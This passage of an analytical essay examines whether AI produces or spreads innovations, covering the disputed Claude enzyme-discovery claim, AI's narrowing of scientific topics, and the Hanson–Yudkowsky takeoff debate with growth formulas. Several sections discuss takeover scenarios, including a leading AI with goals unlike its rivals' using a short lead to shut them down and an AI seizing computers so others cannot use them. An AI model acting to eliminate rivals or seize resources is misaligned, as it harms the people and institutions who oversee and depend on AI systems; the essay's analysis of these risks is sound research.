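A dispute in biology the same month raises more sharply the question of whether AI produces innovations or spreads them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

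Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search genetic databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such an analysis. One agent noticed that in certain viruses the gene for the enzyme lay next to a long array of repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim to novelty concerns the array and the protein.

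Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He later used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and in doing so gave it unpublished drafts about the systems. He also says his group had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Claude used as evidence, and had shared that analysis with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to support his account of his research, and another scientist in the field said many of his own colleagues knew about the systems.

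Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and concedes he cannot show that it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the company has not published its exact prompts.

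These possibilities have different implications for growth. If Mestre's drafts reached the model, Claude spread existing knowledge from one laboratory to another, though without the permission of the people who had produced it. If Anthropic's biologists knew roughly where to look, they produced the discovery and used Claude to search faster. If Claude found the pattern without either kind of help, it has shown that it can produce knowledge, although this finding was not new because people in Copenhagen had already made it.

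There is some reason to think the last of these could be true. The Straits Times' *Anthropic touts AI-led biology discovery* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Several groups were evidently searching the same databases for similar things, and scientists who do that often find the same thing at about the same time. Mestre himself accepts that it could be a coincidence. To settle the matter, outside experts would need to see the prompts, the agents' working records and the training data. They could also look at the other 19 systems the agents wrote reports on. If several of those prove to be real and unknown to specialists, it will matter much less who found this one first.

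Whoever found it, the system is not yet a usable innovation. Human scientists showed in the laboratory that the array produces distinct short RNA molecules when one of the viruses infects a bacterium, so the repeats probably have a function. Nobody knows what that function is or has shown that the system edits genes, and outside scientists have not formally reviewed the work. About 25 years passed between the first sighting of CRISPR's repeats and the first CRISPR gene-editing tool. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are still far from being able to do the delicate, one-off experiments this requires.

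The biologist Ilya Finkelstein thinks AI excels at finding a needle in a haystack, which he distinguishes from making an imaginative breakthrough. He means this as a limit on AI, but it may not limit economic growth severely. In Weitzman's model, the constraint on growth is people's capacity to sift through possible ideas and find the worthwhile ones. A machine that could examine 200,000 candidates in a day would relieve much of that constraint even if it had no imagination, though testing the candidates in the laboratory could still slow progress.

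The dispute may also affect how freely scientists share their work. Mestre says he is shutting down his projects with Claude, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says colleagues have begun to worry about what happens to their prompts. If researchers keep unpublished results away from AI systems, those systems will have fewer results to combine.

### More papers on fewer topics

If AI were already speeding up invention in general, signs of it should appear outside AI companies and a few celebrated discoveries. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such signs in 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as AI spread, the range of topics that scientists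 studied shrank by 4.6 per cent, and they engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

The first result overstates how much AI helps a scientist, since ambitious and well-funded researchers were probably quicker to adopt it. Most of the papers also predate language models, so "AI" here mostly means older methods for finding patterns in data. Those methods work best on questions that already have a lot of data, which would explain why scientists who use them crowd into the same topics. The students in Derex and Boyd's experiment had a similar problem when they could all see the leading solution. A fall of 4.6 per cent is small beside a threefold rise in papers, but it suggests that counting papers exaggerates how much new ground scientists are covering. Agents that can run their own experiments might reverse the narrowing by making neglected questions cheap to study, or worsen it if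 every laboratory uses the same few models to choose its questions.

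## What each answer implies for the speed of an AI takeoff

An AI that speeds up discovery could mainly benefit the project that owns it, letting that project pull far ahead of the rest of the world (a local takeoff), or it could speed up the whole world at about the same time. The outcome depends largely on how quickly an innovation made by one AI reaches the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008.

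### Why first movers gained less each time

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson forecast from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of AI, starting with who had gained most from earlier transitions. He accepted that the first groups to adopt a new growth mode gained an advantage, but thought this advantage had shrunk with each transition. He suggested three reasons for this.

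One is that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy took about 36, and the industrial economy takes less than one. A group with 1 per cent more surviving children than its neighbours would outgrow them by about 40 per cent in 36 generations and replace them completely in 9,000. Hanson supposes that a head start lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time. On that assumption, a head start in the industrial era is too short for one population to replace another.

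Better sharing also reduced inventors' advantage over others. Human ancestors could not pass improvements in their brains to chimpanzees, so those improvements spread only as humans did. People can copy innovations from each other, so an innovation can spread without its inventors displacing anyone.

The remaining reason is that people came to depend on each other over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a lot relative to everyone else. Hanson thinks groups that depend on each other cannot easily displace each other, so a more connected world should make it harder for a small group to pull ahead. He expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality, and he did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

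This trend rests on very few cases, and farming fits it poorly. Farmers' own descendants carried farming across most of Europe, and few of the foragers they met learned to farm. The first farmers therefore gained enormously, and sharing did little to even out the gains. That leaves industry as the only clear case in which sharing did even them out. Hanson also admits that the argument about generations is sensitive to how long a generation lasts, so it could reverse. If an AI copied itself once a day and the economy doubled every month, there would be about 30 generations per doubling, almost as many as farmers had.

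In the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. One was "info leaks". The more competitors learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it, and the smaller the differences between them. Shared standards help them use what leaks. Differences grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Hanson thought leakier information was the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, when one form of life apparently eliminated all others.

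Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that people would use to build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had an excellent start if tools that improve tools could make a small team dominant, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that it would have done much better even if Engelbart had been able to see modern software in advance. Good tools need a few insights and thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

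### An AI that improves its own design

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output helps it produce more. He thinks this is a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Building a better computer mouse did not improve the team's brains. An AI that improved its own design would have a better mind for making the next improvement and would not have to wait for a community of users.

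In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from leaking to others as past human ones had. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because growth would come mostly from rewriting the AI's equivalent of a brain. Even if AIs traded such improvements, people could not install them in their own heads. A takeoff could therefore be shared among AIs and still leave humans behind. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had yet to argue for the key point: "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others". He also asked why an unfriendly AI would fight when it could trade.

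Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starting with a difficulty for his own view. If knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, the leading country should keep getting further ahead, but it does not, because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Chimpanzees, by contrast, kept falling further behind human ancestors because they received none of those ancestors' genetic improvements.

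AI projects would be more like separate species if their designs were so different that an improvement to one was useless to another, or if the leaders kept their methods secret, as hedge funds do. They would be more like countries if their designs were similar and an AI could earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, the way a novelist earns money by selling a novel to many readers.

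Yudkowsky thinks that large enough returns from self-improvement would make these differences unimportant. He gives a deliberately implausible example in which a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds. A rival is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and an AI with different goals from its rivals would have no reason to sell them the trick. In a less extreme version, the nearest rival is seven days behind. If the leader's abilities rise sharply near the end, it could have enough time to shut its rivals down.

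He expects a local takeoff mainly because of these large returns. He is less sure about incompatible designs, and concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their algorithms. Since 2013, the evidence on designs has favoured Hanson, because most leading AI systems are now large neural networks that developers train in broadly similar ways. Developers still can't paste part of one model into another, but they can often reuse the method that produced it.

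Hanson (2023) also doubts that a single advance would be large enough. He says in *What are reasonable AI fears?* that sudden large advances, techniques that improve many abilities, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for a long time are each rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But they are probably not independent, because a technique for self-improvement could easily be sudden and broad, and its owner would have good reason to hide it.

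Hanson's evidence for small steps is better. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the best locomotives had improved with some jumps from about 1800, but that the largest jump made up only a small part of the total improvement. He also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast looks much too slow after the progress of the past few years, but it does not refute his point about locomotives, because fast progress can still consist of small steps.

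This argument is in tension with Hanson's theory of growth. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* says that ordinary innovations are mostly small, but improvements in the process of innovation have come in a few huge lumps. It says each lump was probably completed by one final key change, and the next could multiply growth by 60 or more within a decade. So Hanson himself expects a sudden takeoff, and he needs another reason to think that one project would not make the key change and keep it to itself.

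His view that the past changes were better ways of spreading innovations gives one reason to expect a shared takeoff. A language with one speaker is useless, and so is a scientific society with one member. People can benefit from such changes only by sharing them, whereas a better way of inventing can work for one person in secret. This is probably the strongest link between the spread view and a shared takeoff. It could still fail for AI, because a company that copies skills among a million of its own models has a new way of spreading innovations without sharing them with outsiders.

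### What a four-month lead is worth

The best current evidence about leaks comes from open models, which developers publish for anyone to run or modify. In 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is short by the standards of most technologies, which suggests that AI companies find it hard to keep their advantages to themselves.

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the technology improves. If the leader's technology doubles in productivity every D months and a follower is always L months behind, then:

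leader's productivity ÷ follower's productivity = 2^(L/D)

With the industrial economy's doubling time of 15 years, a four-month lead makes the leader less than 2 per cent more productive. If the technology doubles every year, the same lead makes the leader 26 per cent more productive. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as productive. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead would make the leader only about 18 per cent more productive with monthly doubling, but 128 times as productive if the technology doubled every day.

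The dispute is therefore partly about whether the lag would shrink as fast as the doubling time. Hanson assumes that a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so the lag would shrink in proportion and the leader's advantage would stay the same however fast growth became. This is plausible if AIs do the copying as well as the inventing, but less so if followers also have to buy chips and build power stations, which would still take months or years.

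The four-month figure probably understates the leaders' advantage. It compares released models, but a company can use a stronger model in its own research before releasing it. Benchmark scores can also make an open model look closer than it is in ordinary work. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that people could usually copy a farming or industrial technique once they saw it, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. Open developers can learn a lot from a closed model's answers, but they would learn less if its owner stopped selling access. The lag also reflects independent invention, since an open developer might find the same method without a leak.

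### Whether AI has already had its human leap

Yudkowsky's best historical example of a local takeoff is humanity. Humans shared an ancestor with chimpanzees a few million years ago and then became far more capable than them. If modest changes to a brain could cause this, similar changes to an AI might too. But the example is weaker if the changes mattered mainly because they let humans learn from each other.

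Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed this with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo had found the human example fairly convincing until he looked at the details. He then concluded that a sharp change in culture had caused part of the leap, and that nothing similar would happen when developers trained AI.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a rough estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Pope assumes that an animal's brain makes two small updates a second as it learns, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years. Almost all of these disappear when the animal dies, and its species keeps only a slight change in its genes. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that is equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation.

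Once humans could pass on what they learned, they could use a vast amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model, which learns from the culture people have already accumulated. If he is right, the first acceleration came from spreading innovations better, as Hanson believes, but AI has had that benefit from the start. The human acceleration would then be no reason to expect a similar one from AI.

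Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. He replied that humans might be only 1 per cent past the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they still can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another, as AIs might be able to. He acknowledged that the first 1 per cent could be worth more than the other 99. His evidence for large later gains was printing, which he thought had brought greater returns than speech or writing. That evidence is weak because economists have not found that printing raised economy-wide productivity. In 2021 he added that developers can run more and more of an AI and join the parts together, which nobody can do with human brains.

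A better reply is that AI has received human culture but may not yet be able to add to it as humans do. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (January 2025), Steven Byrnes divides this process into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them without limit. He wrote that public models did not have all three to any significant degree. The mathematical and biological results of 2026 suggest that AI has become much better at generating and selecting ideas. But building on them still mostly depends on people training the next model, so AI's equivalent of the human leap could lie ahead.

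That leap could be abrupt. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo describes research in which culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it passes through about 10 people before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it passes through about 20. Similarly, if AI agents leave notes for each other, a small gain in reliability might turn a collection that gradually fills with errors into one that keeps improving.

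The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects smooth progress for a different reason. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to accumulate culture, so it could miss a simple change that would have helped them greatly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so they should find such changes as they become possible. Ngo thought this plausible but far from certain. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people would keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers have missed such changes before, as when they dismissed neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

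Ngo also argued that people would do the parts of a job that an AI could not, so the AI's economic value would rise gradually as it took over more of the work. Early humans had no species more advanced than themselves to learn from or work with, which may be why their progress was so abrupt. Yudkowsky agreed that AI would probably have little effect on gross domestic product (GDP) at first. But he expected that to change once AI could bypass the human economy, so years of smooth growth would not rule out a sudden takeoff.

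Pope goes too far in saying that evolution provides no evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that almost no historical comparison would survive if we discarded every case whose causes we understand and don't find in AI. His objection is fair, but it also protects Hanson's comparisons with farming and industry. We can reasonably count the human leap as weak evidence that sharp thresholds exist without expecting AI to cross the same one.

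The discussion *Is there a culture overhang?* considers two ways an AI might learn from the culture it inherits. It might quickly learn what humans know and then slow down, because people have made their culture easy to learn but have not yet made the discoveries beyond it. This would be a level effect. Or it might learn little from most of what it reads until it can reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, and then suddenly make use of the whole written record. A model that had just reached human level could look much the same in both cases.

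### When AI does the research on AI

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs gather new training data for themselves or because they do AI research. In the second case, each improvement helps produce the next. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In the research equation from earlier, the growth rate of technology is θ × I^λ / A^β, where I is research effort and A is the level of technology. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that an AI twice as good does twice as much research. Effort then rises in proportion to A, and with the constants combined into θ:

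growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as the AI improves. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second would take about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth 4.2. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years, so a shortage of chips or experiments would have to slow growth before then. If λ is still 1 but β is 2, the difficulty of finding improvements would grow faster than the AI's ability to find them. The second doubling would then take 24 months and the third 48.

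The ratio λ/β, which is r in the earlier formula, is 2 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. Estimates for other kinds of research cover that whole range, so neither outcome is safe to assume. AI companies report that their models already speed up their research, but this does not show that r is above 1, because research speeds up at first in both examples if AIs take over work from people. Better evidence that r is above 1 would be successive improvements of the same size arriving faster even when the companies were not adding computers or staff.

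Accelerating feedback would also increase the value of a fixed lead. In the first example, a leader four months ahead would be about a quarter better than its follower during the first doubling. By the fifth doubling, which takes only three months, the same four-month lead would make the leader about two and a half times as good as the follower.

### Three takeoffs with the same starting lag

So far the lag has been between AI developers. The speed of a takeoff also depends on the lag between the frontier and practice in use across the economy. Suppose that both grow by 1 per cent a year and that practice is 15 years behind. The best techniques are then about 1.16 times as productive as the average. From year 0, AI could cut the lag to 5 years over a period of 5 years, raise the frontier's growth rate to 10 per cent, or do both. The lag formula, with continuous compounding, gives these results:

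| Effect of AI | Growth of practice, years 0–5 | Years 5–15 | After year 15 | Frontier ÷ practice in year 15 | Practice in year 20 (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.16 | 122 |
| Faster spread | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.05 | 135 |
| Faster production | 1% | 1% | 10% | 4.5 | 192 |
| Both | 3% | 10% | 10% | 1.65 | 521 |

If AI only spreads existing techniques, the effect is quick and fairly small. Users absorb 15 years of improvements in 5 years, so growth triples and then falls back. Nobody gains a large lead, because by the end the best techniques are only 5 per cent better than the average.

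If AI speeds up only the production of innovations, productivity in practice keeps growing at its old rate for 15 years, because users are still adopting techniques from before year 0. Over those years the frontier would move from 1.16 to about 4.5 times the level of practice, and a firm that used its own discoveries at once would be far more productive than the average firm. A local takeoff could therefore be well advanced before it appeared in economic statistics.

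When AI speeds up both the production and the spread of innovations, growth is 3 per cent for five years and 10 per cent from then on. This is the fastest takeoff of the three, but the frontier settles at only 1.65 times practice. In general this ratio is e^(gL), where g is the frontier's growth rate and L is the lag, so faster production raises it and faster spread lowers it. If the frontier grew by 30 per cent a year, a five-year lag would again put it at about 4.5 times practice.

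AI is unlikely to change one process without affecting the other. If inventors need to see how a technique works for its users, slow adoption would also slow the frontier's growth, and the second case would be less extreme. If people recombine the techniques that reach them, faster spread would raise the frontier's growth rate, and the first case would come to resemble the third. The growth models give some support to this effect but do not show that it would be large.

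A wide gap between the frontier and common practice also does not mean that one project controls the frontier. If the best techniques are public but most firms are slow to use them, new firms can adopt them and share the advantage. One project can keep the advantage only if it keeps the techniques secret or owns something else its competitors need. If techniques leak quickly between AI developers but other firms adopt them slowly, the most likely outcome is a group of leading companies that stay close to each other but pull away from the rest of the economy, much as the countries of Western Europe pulled away from the rest of the world.

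There are good reasons to expect slow adoption of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions change slowly, so AI's economic effects will probably take decades even if the technology improves quickly. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Such delays also limit how much AI can speed up the spread of other innovations.

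The share of firms that have adopted AI is a poor measure of how far this process has gone. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or AI runs its whole factory. Earlier technologies often reached a country long before they were widely used there, and the same is probably true within firms. Better measures would be how many hours of work AI does and how quickly better methods spread from one firm to others.

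Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest while AI has to fit into existing organisations. The fully automated firms that Dwarkesh Patel describes would not have to retrain anyone, and could take customers from older firms instead of waiting for them to change. Farming spread across Europe in a similar way. Laws and customers' habits would still slow such firms, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

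### Growth from more workers

AI could also speed up growth without producing or spreading any innovations, by increasing the number of workers. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson explained that factories could make brain emulations as fast as they could build the computers to run them, whereas raising a human worker takes about two decades. He estimated that such an economy could double roughly every month, and that competition among so many workers would drive wages to near subsistence.

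Suppose the computers and equipment for one AI worker cost $50,000, and the worker earns $50,000 a year after power and repairs. An owner who reinvested everything would double the number of workers every year, all using the same techniques. For the number to double every month, each worker would have to earn back its cost in about a month. That would be a new growth mode, since total capacity would double much faster than before, even though the techniques in use had not improved.

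This is a serious objection to treating every acceleration as a change in the spread or production of innovations, and it is why Hanson doubts his own forecast.

But growth of this kind can run out. In Kremer's model, land is fixed and output is proportional to p^b, where p is the number of workers. If b is two-thirds and techniques do not improve, output per worker halves after three doublings of the workforce, and owners soon have less to reinvest. AI workers need little farmland, but they need energy, minerals and places to put machines. If these matter much less than land did, so that b is 0.95, output per worker halves only after 20 doublings, when the workforce is about a million times as large. The industrial era has had only ten doublings so far, so multiplying workers could sustain a whole growth mode if these resources remained plentiful. If they became scarce, growth would again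 depend on innovations, although some of the new workers could be researchers who produced them.

Leaks would also do less to even out this kind of takeoff. Yudkowsky noted in the debate that many people can use the same design, but an AI that takes over a computer can keep others from using that computer. If a design leaks from a company with a million chips to one with a hundred thousand, the second company can run equally good AI workers but only a tenth as many. If both reinvest everything and grow at the same rate, the first company will keep its tenfold advantage.
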